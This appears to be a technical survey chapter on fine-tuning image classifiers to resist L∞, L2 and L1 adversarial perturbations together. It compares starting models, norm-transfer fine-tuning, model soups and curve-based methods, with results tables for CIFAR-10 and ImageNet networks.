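At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, L∞ is the hardest of the three norms. When a ResNet-18 is trained from scratch against a single norm, its accuracy in that norm is 48.1% for L∞, 59.5% for L1 and 68.7% for L2. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, and in these experiments L∞ accuracy is always the lowest, or tied for lowest, after fine-tuning. A good starting model therefore still has a lot of L∞ accuracy after three epochs of fine-tuning.

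The L∞ network loses 3.8 points of its L∞ accuracy and keeps 44.3%. The L2 and L1 networks gain 10.9 and 18.5 points, but both end just below 41%. The L∞ network also gains 41 points in L1, where it began with almost no robustness. Three epochs therefore supply most of the missing L1 robustness but don't quite make up for a lack of L∞ robustness. Croce and Hein give essentially this reason for the advantage of starting from the L∞ network.

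The comparison of methods gives some support to the explanation that the L1-trained network mainly lacks time to learn L∞ robustness. With MAX and MSD, which use most of their updates on L∞, the L1 start is only about a point behind the L∞ start. With SAT and AVG, which give L∞ a third of the training, the gap is two to three points. The L2 start fits this explanation less well, since it is still 3.6 points behind with MSD.

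The L1 start beats the L2 start because of its L1 accuracy, as both end with nearly the same L∞ accuracy. The L1-trained network still has 55.3% L1 accuracy, and almost every image that withstands the L∞ attack also withstands the L1 attack. Its union accuracy is therefore only 0.2 points below its L∞ accuracy, compared with 1.3 points for the L2 start.

This suggests starting from the network that is most robust in the norm that will most limit the final model's robustness to the union. Croce and Hein's MNIST experiment is consistent with this. E-AT from scratch was weakest in L2, and a network trained against L2 was a good starting point, though they also enlarged the training radii in that experiment.

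### Starting from an ordinary classifier

Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images with E-AT for the same three epochs. The table compares it with a model that was adversarially trained for L∞ before fine-tuning. Both results come from the same set of single runs, so the L∞ figures differ slightly from the means over five seeds.

| Starting model | Clean before | Clean after | L∞ after | L2 after | L1 after | Union after |
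|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 66.6% | 29.9% | 50.1% | 38.5% | 29.8% |
| L∞-trained | 83.7% | 82.3% | 43.4% | 68.0% | 48.0% | 41.2% |

The ordinary network begins with 0% robust accuracy in every norm, so 29.8% is a real gain. However, its clean accuracy falls by 27.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for the L∞-trained network. Longer fine-tuning narrows the gap, but after 15 epochs the ordinary network still has only 40.0% union accuracy and 76.0% clean accuracy.

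Much of the ordinary start's deficit comes from lower accuracy on clean images. Of the clean images that each network labels correctly, about 58% withstand the L1 attack. For the union, the share is 45% with the ordinary start and 50% with the L∞ start. If the ordinary start had kept its 45% share but matched the L∞ start's clean accuracy, its union accuracy would be nearly 37%, closing about seven of the eleven points. This estimate is probably too high, since a less accurate network probably gets mostly the easy images right, and those are likely to be easier to defend. Still, it suggests that a robust starting model contributes more than robustness. Such a model can also classify attacked images without first unlearning much of what it uses on clean ones.

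Croce and Hein don't report results for three epochs of E-AT starting from random weights, so it is unclear how much of the 29.8% comes from the ordinary training and how much a network would learn in three epochs without it.

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) had earlier been much more optimistic about starting from a normally trained network. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, they proposed adversarially fine-tuning such a network for ten epochs, against L∞ attacks only. Their main change was to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. It starts small and rises over the first few epochs to preserve what the network learned from clean images, then falls quickly to avoid overfitting to the attacked ones. When they tested different schedules, holding the learning rate steady for longer raised robustness on the training images but lowered both clean and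 robust accuracy on the test images.

On CIFAR-10, at the usual radius of 8/255, a fine-tuned WideResNet-28-10 reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for conventional adversarial training on a slightly deeper network. On ImageNet, at the smaller radius of 2/255, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached 69.5% and 43.0%, compared with 68.0% and 45.0% for conventional training.

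The weak point of Jeddi and colleagues' work is the evaluation, which measured robustness only with 20-step PGD. They argued that a network that withstands PGD withstands every attack based on first-order gradients. This argument doesn't hold, because Croce and Hein had shown with AutoAttack earlier that year that other gradient attacks can succeed where plain PGD fails. Croce and Hein's fine-tuning study also points out this weakness. The 51.7% is plausible, since a conventionally trained ResNet-50 has 50.9% L∞ accuracy and 88.7% clean accuracy under Croce and Hein's stronger test, but a stronger attack might lower it considerably.

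The claimed saving of up to ten times seems to apply only to someone who already has an ordinarily trained network. Jeddi and colleagues list 486 minutes for their method and 5,418 for conventional adversarial training. Ordinary training of a similar network for 200 epochs took 780 minutes. At that rate, ten epochs of fine-tuning with attacks would take somewhat over 400 minutes, so the 486 minutes seem to cover the fine-tuning alone. Including the ordinary training, the saving is a little over fourfold.

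Jeddi and colleagues used a larger network, more epochs and a single norm, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. After ten epochs of E-AT, Croce and Hein's ordinary ResNet-18 had 37.1% accuracy in L∞. The papers also use nearly opposite learning-rate schedules. Croce and Hein start at the highest rate and divide it by ten after each epoch, which suits a network that is already robust to attacks but may work poorly for one that isn't.

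Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, give another reason to doubt the recipe. They fine-tuned networks with ordinary pre-training on new classification tasks under L∞ attacks. When the attacks were at full strength from the beginning, the networks were slow to start learning the task. At a radius of 4/255, accuracy on held-out clean images first passed 5% at around epoch 10 on a dataset of varied objects, epoch 25 on car models, and after epoch 30 on aircraft models. Longer delays went with lower final clean accuracy.

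The proposed remedy is to start training with no perturbation and later increase the radius linearly to its full value. With a Swin transformer on the aircraft task, this raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Where fixed-strength training already worked acceptably, the schedule mostly helped clean accuracy. On dog breeds, for example, clean accuracy rose from 61.9% to 72.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 26.9% to 24.3%.

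These results weaken a 2023 claim by Liu and colleagues that robust pre-training is necessary for robustness on a new task. They don't show that starting from an ordinary model can match starting from a robust one for the union of three norms. Ngnawé and colleagues studied only L∞, and their networks had to learn new classes, whereas Croce and Hein's ordinary ResNet-18 had already been trained on CIFAR-10. E-AT with a gradually growing radius would test the ordinary model more fairly than the three epochs at the full radius.

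The quality of an ordinarily trained starting model matters too. Jeddi and colleagues added 500,000 images to the ordinary training on CIFAR-10 but not to the fine-tuning, and robust accuracy rose from 51.7% to 52.8%. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 whose ordinary training had used around a billion images. After the same ten epochs, its robust accuracy was 50.5% instead of 43.0%, and its clean accuracy was 74.5% instead of 69.5%. All of these figures come from the same weak attack, but the ImageNet gain is large.

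### A start trained on perceptual distance

A starting model can be robust without having been trained against any Lp norm. In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues introduced perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which limits the LPIPS distance between the original and perturbed images. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in a neural network, and it matches human judgements of similarity more closely than an Lp norm does.

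Croce and Hein fine-tuned a PAT-trained ResNet-50 with E-AT for three epochs on CIFAR-10, and did the same with two ResNet-50 networks trained against L∞ and L2.

| Original training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 82.6 → 83.7 | 31.1 → 43.7 | 62.4 → 68.5 | 33.6 → 50.7 | 27.7 → 42.3 |
| L∞ | 88.7 → 86.2 | 50.9 → 46.0 | 59.4 → 70.1 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| L2 | 91.5 → 87.8 | 29.7 → 43.1 | 70.3 → 70.8 | 27.0 → 50.2 | 23.0 → 41.7 |

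The PAT network starts with the highest union accuracy but loses that lead after fine-tuning. It reaches 42.3%, between the results from L∞ and L2, and the whole range is 1.7 points. It improves in every column, including clean accuracy, where it starts nearly nine points below the L2-trained network and ends about four points behind. The starting model evidently needs some robustness from its earlier training, but that robustness needn't come from training on any of the target norms.

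### Large networks on CIFAR-10

Brief fine-tuning saves the most on networks that few people can afford to train from scratch. The largest network Croce and Hein tried, WideResNet-70-16, is far deeper and wider than a ResNet-18. They took most of their starting models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, and fine-tuned each with E-AT for three epochs. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and an asterisk marks networks trained on extra images. Gowal and colleagues released four of these networks, and Carmon and colleagues released one of the two WideResNet-28-10 networks.

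| Starting model | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-20, L∞ (Gowal) | 87.2 → 88.3 | 56.6 → 49.3 | 63.7 → 71.8 | 8.5 → 51.2 | 8.5 → 46.2 |
| WRN-28-10*, L∞ (Carmon) | 90.3 → 90.3 | 59.1 → 52.6 | 65.7 → 74.7 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 8.0 → 48.7 |
| WRN-28-10*, L∞ (Gowal) | 89.9 → 91.2 | 62.9 → 53.9 | 67.2 → 76.0 | 10.8 → 56.9 | 10.8 → 50.1 |
| WRN-70-16*, L∞ (Gowal) | 90.7 → 91.6 | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
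| WRN-70-16*, L2 (Gowal) | 94.1 → 91.2 | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |

Fine-tuning raises the union accuracy of the L∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 from 8.1% to 51.2%, which Croce and Hein believed was the highest anyone had reported. Its L2 accuracy rises by 11.3 points, to 3.5 points below that of the same architecture trained specifically against L2. However, its L∞ accuracy falls by 11.3 points, about three times as much as the ResNet-18's.

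The more L∞ accuracy a network starts with, the more it generally loses in fine-tuning. The ResNet-50 in the previous table started at 50.9% and lost 4.9 points. The WideResNet-70-16 started at 65.6%, which is 14.7 points higher, and had 7.8 points more union accuracy after fine-tuning, so it kept about half of its lead. These two networks also differ in size and extra data. The two WideResNet-28-10 networks share an architecture and were fine-tuned with the same extra images, and the one that started with 3.8 points more L∞ accuracy finished with 1.4 points more union accuracy.

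Starting from an L2-trained model instead of an L∞-trained one makes little difference for the WideResNet-70-16. After fine-tuning, the L2-trained version is 1.5 points lower in union accuracy and within 2.5 points on every other measure, although the two networks began more than 20 points apart in both L∞ and L1 accuracy.

Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, so a union accuracy of 51.2% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 1.5-point gap between the two WideResNet-70-16 networks amounts to 15 images. The comparison is more precise than the standard error suggests if both networks were tested on the same images, but each was fine-tuned only once. The L∞ start did better than the L2 start for the ResNet-18, the ResNet-50 and the WideResNet-70-16, which is stronger evidence than any single gap.

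The extra data matters for interpreting the best results. It consists of 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues selected from a larger collection and labelled with a classifier. In fine-tuning, half of each batch came from this set and half from the 50,000 ordinary training images. An epoch ended when the network had seen all the ordinary images, so three epochs used about 150,000 extra images and twice as many weight updates as three epochs without the extra data.

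Croce and Hein note that many fine-tuned networks beat the WideResNet-28-10 networks they trained from scratch for all three norms, which reached 46.4% with E-AT and 47.4% with MAX. Every fine-tuned network that did so was trained with extra data. The WideResNet-34-20, which used none, reached 46.2%. Fine-tuning therefore roughly matches training from scratch here, and its main advantage is making it practical to adapt large networks trained with extra data.

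Fine-tuning preserved or slightly improved the clean accuracy of all four L∞-trained WideResNets, but it lowered that of the L2-trained WideResNet-70-16 by 2.9 points. L∞ training probably reduces clean accuracy more than L2 training does. When Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch against one norm each, clean accuracy was 84.0% with L∞, 85.9% with L1 and 88.9% with L2. Replacing some L∞ batches with L1 batches may let an L∞-trained network recover a little of that loss.

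### ImageNet after one epoch

ImageNet is a harder test because the networks are fine-tuned for only one epoch and the L∞-trained ones start with almost no L1 robustness. Croce and Hein applied E-AT to three ResNet-50 networks and two small vision transformers, DeiT-S and XCiT-S, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. The two L∞-trained ResNet-50 networks come from Engstrom and colleagues and from Bai and colleagues.

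| Starting model | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L∞ (Engstrom) | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ (Bai) | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| DeiT-S, L∞ | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S, L∞ | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
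| ResNet-50, L2 (Engstrom) | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

Among the ResNet-50 networks, the best starting model is now the one trained against L2. The rule from CIFAR-10 still applies, but a different norm limits the union accuracy. After fine-tuning, every network has its lowest robust accuracy in L1, and its union accuracy is within 2.3 points of that figure. The L2-trained network has an advantage in L1 because it starts with 14.0% robust accuracy there, while the L∞-trained networks start with none.

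L1 is the hardest norm here only because of the chosen radii. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10 when Jiang and Singh reduced the L∞ radius to 4/255 or 2/255, so an L∞ start may not be best at those radii either, though they didn't compare starting norms. By that rule, the best start on ImageNet would be a network trained against L1 from the beginning, but Croce and Hein had none and knew of no earlier ImageNet model with reported L1 robustness.

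The L2-trained network has another advantage, a larger training radius, which has little to do with its norm. Engstrom and colleagues trained it at an L2 radius of 3, while the test uses a radius of 2. Croce and Hein attribute the rise in its robust accuracy in all three norms, including L2, to this larger radius. The radius may also explain some of the network's initial L1 robustness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting norm.

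Starting from the L2-trained network has only a small benefit. Its 14-point lead in L1 robustness before fine-tuning shrinks after one epoch to 1.4 points over Engstrom's L∞-trained network and 0.9 over Bai's. Bai's network ends with 3.4 points more clean accuracy than the L2-trained one. With one run per network, these differences are too small to show which network is the better start.

The architecture makes a larger difference. XCiT-S has the best result in every column, with 26.7% union accuracy and 68.0% clean accuracy, down from 72.8% before fine-tuning. DeiT-S and Bai's ResNet-50 are a closer comparison because they started with nearly the same clean and L∞ accuracy. They end a point apart in union accuracy, but the ResNet-50 loses 8.1 points of clean accuracy and 7.5 points of L∞ accuracy, while DeiT-S loses 3.8 and 3.4. Before fine-tuning, DeiT-S already had 40.1% L2 accuracy, compared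 with 15.6% for the ResNet-50. Perhaps a network that already resists L2 attacks has to change less to resist all three, but comparing two networks isn't enough to tell whether this or some other property of transformers is responsible.

### Are robust features shared across norms?

The experiments show that a robust network is a much better starting point than an ordinary one, even if it has almost no robustness in one of the target norms, but they don't show why. A natural explanation is that adversarial training against any norm makes a network rely on features, such as shapes, that small perturbations of any kind can't easily change. Fine-tuning would then only have to adjust how the network uses those features. The PAT result fits this explanation, and so does the finding that large starting differences between norms nearly vanish within three epochs.

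Other explanations also fit. A robust model fine-tuned for three epochs has had far more adversarial training in total than an ordinary model fine-tuned for three epochs, so the ordinary start is at a disadvantage whatever the features are. A robust network may also be easier to optimize, because full-strength attacks don't make its loss explode in the first few hundred updates. Ngnawé and colleagues greatly improved the results from some ordinary starts by changing only the schedule of the perturbation radius, which makes this second explanation hard to dismiss.

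Recent work on shared features offers indirect evidence. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on one adversarially trained network fool other such networks unusually well, and suggests that these networks share more semantically meaningful features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured how closely pairs of classifiers match in the input regions where they are sensitive to attack. The similarity was close to zero whenever a pair included a non-robust classifier, but consistently positive between robust classifiers, even those with different architectures.

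Both findings suggest that robust networks have something in common that ordinary networks lack. They do not show that an L∞-trained network already has the features it needs to resist L1 attacks, partly because two networks can share weaknesses without sharing useful features.

Measuring the features directly is difficult because the choice of measure can substantially change the result. Jones and colleagues found in 2022 that robust networks have highly similar internal representations, using a popular measure, linear CKA. Because linear CKA has known flaws, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) repeats the measurements with three other measures.

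*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compared 30 defences across norms and found strong asymmetries, and the norm used in training did not by itself predict broad robustness. Similarly, the L∞-trained ImageNet networks ranged from 15.6% to 45.3% in L2 robustness before fine-tuning. If robust features are shared across norms, a network evidently doesn't use them well against a new norm until it has trained on that norm. It is therefore better to measure a starting model's robustness in every target norm than to rely on the norm it was trained on.

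A more direct test would train only the last layer of an L∞-trained network on L1 attacks, with the other layers frozen. If L1 accuracy rose nearly as much as it does when all the weights can change, the network must already have had the necessary features. If it barely rose, full fine-tuning must be building new features in the earlier layers, and the advantage of starting from a robust model would have to come largely from something other than features it already had.

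## Moving robustness from one norm to another

If an operator expects attacks only in the new norm, such as L1 attacks that change a few pixels heavily, fine-tuning can use that norm alone instead of dividing a few epochs between norms. L1 is the obvious target for an L∞-trained network. *Auto-ART* (2026) retests ten classifiers from RobustBench and reports that the L∞-trained ones are consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

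The procedure is the same as E-AT, except that the trainer attacks every batch in the target norm instead of choosing between norms. It includes nothing to preserve the robustness the network already had. Croce and Hein again use three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the initial learning rate is 0.05 or 0.01, whichever works better. On ImageNet, it is 0.01, except for XCiT-S, which needs 0.0005, and the rate falls tenfold after each third of the epoch.

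### Three epochs on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two large WideResNet-70-16 networks from Gowal and colleagues and for the L1-trained ResNet-18. An asterisk again marks networks trained with extra images.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned on | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16*, L∞ | nothing | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| | L2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
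| | L1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| WRN-70-16*, L2 | nothing | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| | L∞ | 92.3 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| | L1 | 92.8 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-18, L1 | nothing | 87.1 | 22.0 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| | L∞ | 82.7 | 44.2 | 66.6 | 25.4 |
| | L2 | 88.0 | 31.0 | 69.8 | 39.7 |

Three epochs of fine-tuning on L1 raise the L1 accuracy of the L∞-trained WideResNet from 8.1% to 70.2%, but cut its L∞ accuracy almost in half, from 65.6% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning the L1-trained ResNet-18 on L∞ causes a similar loss. Its L∞ accuracy rises by 22 points, but its L1 accuracy falls by 35.

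L2 robustness survives much better. The L2-trained WideResNet loses 8.2 points of L2 accuracy when fine-tuned on L∞ and 6.0 when fine-tuned on L1. Training on L∞ or L1 evidently preserves much of the resistance to L2 attacks, as one would expect if L2 perturbations are intermediate between the other two kinds. Fine-tuning the L∞-trained WideResNet on L2, without any L1 attacks, also raises its L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 34.0%.

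A fine-tuned network can keep some robustness to the norm it was first trained on. After three epochs of fine-tuning on L∞, the ResNet-18 first trained on L1 still has 25.4% L1 accuracy, while the same architecture trained on L∞ from scratch has 6.3%.

When the two WideResNets are fine-tuned for L1 robustness, the L2-trained one starts with higher L1 accuracy than the L∞-trained one (34.6% against 8.1%) but finishes lower (68.9% against 70.2%). Croce and Hein call this surprising. The final gap is only 13 test images, with one run per model, which is too small to show a real advantage for the L∞-trained one.

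A head start of more than 26 points vanished in three epochs, much as large head starts shrank under E-AT, and this needs explaining.

### How close fine-tuning comes to a specialised model

A fair comparison needs the same architecture and, ideally, the same data. Six of the results have a counterpart that was robust in the target norm from its original training:

| Network | Target | Specialised model | Fine-tuned from another norm |
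|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16* | L2 | 81.7% | 80.0% (from L∞) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16* | L∞ | 65.6% | 58.5% (from L2) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L2 | 68.7% | 69.8% (from L1) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 48.1% | 44.2% (from L1) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L2 | 40.5% | 41.5% (from L∞) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L∞ | 29.8% | 31.5% (from L2) |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning for L2 robustness comes within two points of the specialised L2 models or slightly passes them, but fine-tuning for L∞ robustness falls four to seven points short of the specialised L∞ models.

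On ImageNet, the fine-tuned networks outperform the specialised models in both comparisons, but those models are weak baselines. The specialised L2 network was trained at a larger radius than the one used for testing, and in L∞ the ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues reaches 36.7%, well above either figure in the table.

The most impressive result, 70.2% robust accuracy in L1, has no comparable baseline. The previous L1 record on CIFAR-10, 60.3%, was set by the ResNet-18 above, a far smaller network trained without extra images. Croce and Hein acknowledge this when they report the 9.9-point improvement. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since the larger WideResNet-28-10 reached only 61.6% when they trained it against L1 from scratch, also without extra images. The extra data and better original training of the WideResNet-70-16 may therefore matter more. A WideResNet-70-16 trained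 against L1 throughout, with the same data, might well beat 70.2%. The result does show that three epochs of fine-tuning are enough to make an L∞-robust network that took a lot of compute to train useful against L1 attacks.

### One epoch on ImageNet

| Starting model | Fine-tuned on | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S, L∞ | nothing | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 |
| | L2 | 71.5 | 35.9 | 51.4 | 9.5 |
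| | L1 | 65.8 | 25.2 | 47.1 | 33.9 |
| DeiT-S, L∞ | nothing | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 3.1 |
| | L2 | 66.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| | L1 | 61.0 | 23.9 | 42.9 | 30.1 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ (Engstrom) | nothing | 62.9 | 29.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| | L2 | 62.9 | 25.5 | 41.5 | 8.4 |
| | L1 | 57.7 | 18.0 | 37.6 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50, L2 (Engstrom) | nothing | 58.7 | 25.0 | 40.5 | 14.0 |
| | L∞ | 59.1 | 31.5 | 40.1 | 7.5 |
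| | L1 | 56.8 | 18.0 | 37.1 | 28.7 |

On ImageNet, moving from L∞ to L1 lowers clean accuracy the most, by 7.0 points for XCiT-S, 5.4 for DeiT-S and 5.2 for the ResNet-50. Moving from L∞ to L2 lowers it by at most 1.3 points. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained WideResNet gained clean accuracy when it learned L1, and the largest drop, 4.4 points, came from moving from L1 to L∞. On both datasets, clean accuracy falls most when the model moves to the norm that is hardest at the chosen radii, which is L1 on ImageNet and L∞ on CIFAR-10.

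After fine-tuning, the L2-trained ResNet-50 ends with L1 robustness 1.3 points higher than the L∞-trained one. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained model finished ahead by the same margin, so the results don't consistently favor an L∞ start for reaching L1 robustness. Architecture matters more, since XCiT-S starts with far less L1 robustness than the L2-trained ResNet-50 but ends 5.2 points ahead of it.

Giving up robustness in the other norms is easier to justify when the target is L1 than when it is L2. The L∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 has 11.9 points more L1 accuracy after L1 fine-tuning than after E-AT, though 20.4 points less in L∞. After L2 fine-tuning, it has only 1.8 points more L2 accuracy than after E-AT, and 24.3 points less in L1. For XCiT-S, the two methods reach nearly the same L2 accuracy (51.4% and 51.3%), and the only real benefit of training on L2 alone is 3.5 points of clean accuracy.

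### Averaging the weights of the copies

Fine-tuning the same robust model separately on each norm gives a set of specialised copies. An operator could store them all and load the one that suits the expected attack. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, showed that the copies can also be merged into a single network, called a model soup, by averaging their weights:

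$$\theta_w = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Each θᵢ is the full list of weights of one copy, and wᵢ is that copy's share. If an L∞-trained model has a share of 0.7 and its L1-tuned copy has 0.3, every weight in the soup is 70% of the original's value plus 30% of the copy's. The soup is an ordinary network of the same size, so it needs one forward pass per image, whereas averaging the outputs of several networks needs one pass through each.

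Averaging makes sense only if each weight has a similar function in every copy. Two networks trained from different random weights may detect the same feature with different neurons, so averaging them would mix unrelated weights. Copies fine-tuned briefly from one model still correspond closely enough to be averaged.

Croce and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 against each norm for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned each on the other two norms for ten epochs. A model soup is a weighted average of the models' parameters. In a soup of the original L∞ model and its L1 fine-tuned copy, giving the copy more weight gradually lowers L∞ accuracy and raises L1 accuracy. Users can choose any mix of the two without further training. With SAT, each change to how often a norm is drawn would require another training run.

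Soups compare better with joint training when the two norms are more similar. When one of the norms is L2, soups do about as well as the joint training methods MAX and SAT, and some are more robust than the models specialised for either norm. For L∞ and L1, MAX and SAT both do better than the soups.

The same weakness appears with all three norms. Croce and colleagues tried soups of three models, varying the mixing coefficients in steps of 0.2. The best soup reached 42.0% union accuracy, compared with 47.2% for MAX after ten epochs of fine-tuning. The soup's 42.0% is still a large improvement on single-norm training, since the same architecture trained from scratch against one norm reached at most 31.3% in Croce and Hein's tests. The best soup contained no L2-tuned copy, which fits E-AT's premise.

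Someone who only wants high union accuracy has little reason to choose a soup, because making the L1 copy takes about as much computation per epoch as E-AT, which trains for the union directly. Soups are useful when the desired balance is unknown or likely to change, and a new copy can be added without repeating the earlier training.

Mixing weights can even improve robustness in the original norm. Croce and colleagues mixed an L∞-trained model with its L2-tuned copy, and L∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest when the original had a 0.9 share. On ImageNet, the best share was above 1, which means subtracting a little of the L2 copy. Averaging weights is known to help robustness in general, which might explain the CIFAR-10 result but can't explain why subtraction helps.

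### Soups for other changes in the images

The copies also help when images change for reasons other than an attack. Croce and colleagues mixed an L∞-robust vision transformer with its L2 and L1 copies and a copy fine-tuned on clean images. They tested more than 450 mixtures on ImageNet and seven variants of it, including sketches and corrupted photographs, and chose the best mixture for each dataset using about 1,000 labelled images. Further tests suggested that around 100 would be enough.

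These soups averaged 64.2% accuracy over the eight datasets. The best competing method, AdvProp, which trains on clean and attacked images together, averaged 60.1%. Nearly all of this lead comes from one dataset, Conflict Stimuli, whose images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Without it, the averages are 63.8% and 63.2%. Conflict Stimuli is also the only dataset where the mixture was selected on all 1,280 test images, so the soups' score of 67.0% on it is somewhat optimistic. A single mixture used for all eight datasets averaged 59.5%, slightly below AdvProp.

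In the best mixture for Conflict Stimuli, the clean-tuned copy had a share of −0.4. Croce and colleagues suggest that subtracting this copy reduces the network's reliance on texture, which is plausible but untested. Their method is limited in practice because it needs labelled examples of the new images and searches a coarse fixed grid. They also mixed only clean-tuned and Lp-robust models.

### Trained paths between specialised models

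A soup of two copies lies on the straight line between them in weight space. Later work trains a curved path instead. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) reports that an ordinary low-loss path between an L∞-trained and an L2-trained network does not contain models with high robustness to several norms. The remedy is to train the path itself on adversarial examples.

Wang, Li and Hero (2024), in *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks*, made this cheaper with a method called ERMC. It uses brief fine-tuning to create the second end of the path:

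1. Train a network against L∞ and keep it as one end.
2. Fine-tune a copy on L1 for ten epochs and keep that as the other end.
3. Connect the ends by a curve whose shape depends on one further set of weights, θ:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_\infty + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,\theta_{\infty\to 1}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

4. For 50 epochs, pick a random t for each batch, attack the network at that point with the worse of the L∞ and L1 steps, and update only θ.
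5. Choose the point on the curve with the best accuracy in its weaker norm.

On CIFAR-10, with an L2 radius of 1 instead of 0.5, the chosen network had 82.7% clean accuracy, compared with 79.3% for E-AT trained for 200 epochs. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 3.5 points higher for L∞, but 0.6 points lower for L2 and 3.9 points lower for L1. These results reflect a different balance between the norms more than a clear improvement.

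Wang and colleagues also averaged the outputs of five networks from the curve and reported 51.4% union accuracy, ten points above E-AT. This requires five forward passes per image, and the union figures were measured with plain PGD. Using three networks instead of one raised L∞ accuracy under PGD but lowered it by two points under AutoAttack. The L∞-trained baseline's reported union accuracy (21.9%) is also higher than its L1 accuracy under the same attacks (16.6%), which is impossible because union accuracy counts only images that withstand every attack.

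*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) combines several points on such a curve in one network. The network has a shared body and three layers with four versions each, taken from the points that do best on clean images or in one of the three norms. At each of these layers, a small router picks one version for each input. An attacker could try to steer an image towards a version that is weak against the attack, so Zhang and Wang only use points whose worst single-norm accuracy is within two percentage points of the best on the curve.

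This raised union accuracy over the stronger of MSD and ERMC by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and by 2.1 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Zhang and Wang did not compare it with E-AT or soups. The CIFAR-100 recipe is also long, with 150 epochs for the models at each end, 50 for the curve and 50 for the final network. Producing one end model by fine-tuning the other, as in ERMC, could remove much of that training.

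Another approach replaces the set of copies with one network that takes the expected threat as an extra input. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, feed in the perturbation size, use it to adjust the network's internal channels, and train over a range of sizes. They report that the network matches or beats a full set of models, each specialised for one size, with 4.6% more parameters than a single model. Their method varies the perturbation size but not the norm, so it doesn't yet replace separate L∞, L2 and L1 copies.

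## Epochs, attack steps and running time

Training a curve between two specialised networks takes 50 epochs or more, whereas E-AT adapts a network in three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Epoch counts are a poor way to compare running times, though, because an epoch of MAX takes nearly three times as long as one of E-AT, and a three-epoch run is only quick overall if somebody has already trained the starting model.

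### The recipe

Croce and Hein fine-tune with these settings:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 3 | 1 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.05 or 0.01 | 0.01 (0.0005 for XCiT-S) |
| Tenfold reductions | after each epoch | after each third of the epoch |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 or 192 |
| Attack steps, L∞ and L2 | 10 | 5 |
| Attack steps, L1 | 10 | 15 |

On CIFAR-10, the higher learning rate works best for the smaller networks. On ImageNet, XCiT-S and the ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues use the smaller batch because 256 images don't fit in the GPU's memory.

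CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so three epochs take about 1,170 weight updates, of which only the first 390 use the full learning rate. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images, so one epoch takes roughly 5,000 updates. That is about four times as many as three epochs on CIFAR-10, which makes the one-epoch results on ImageNet a little less surprising.

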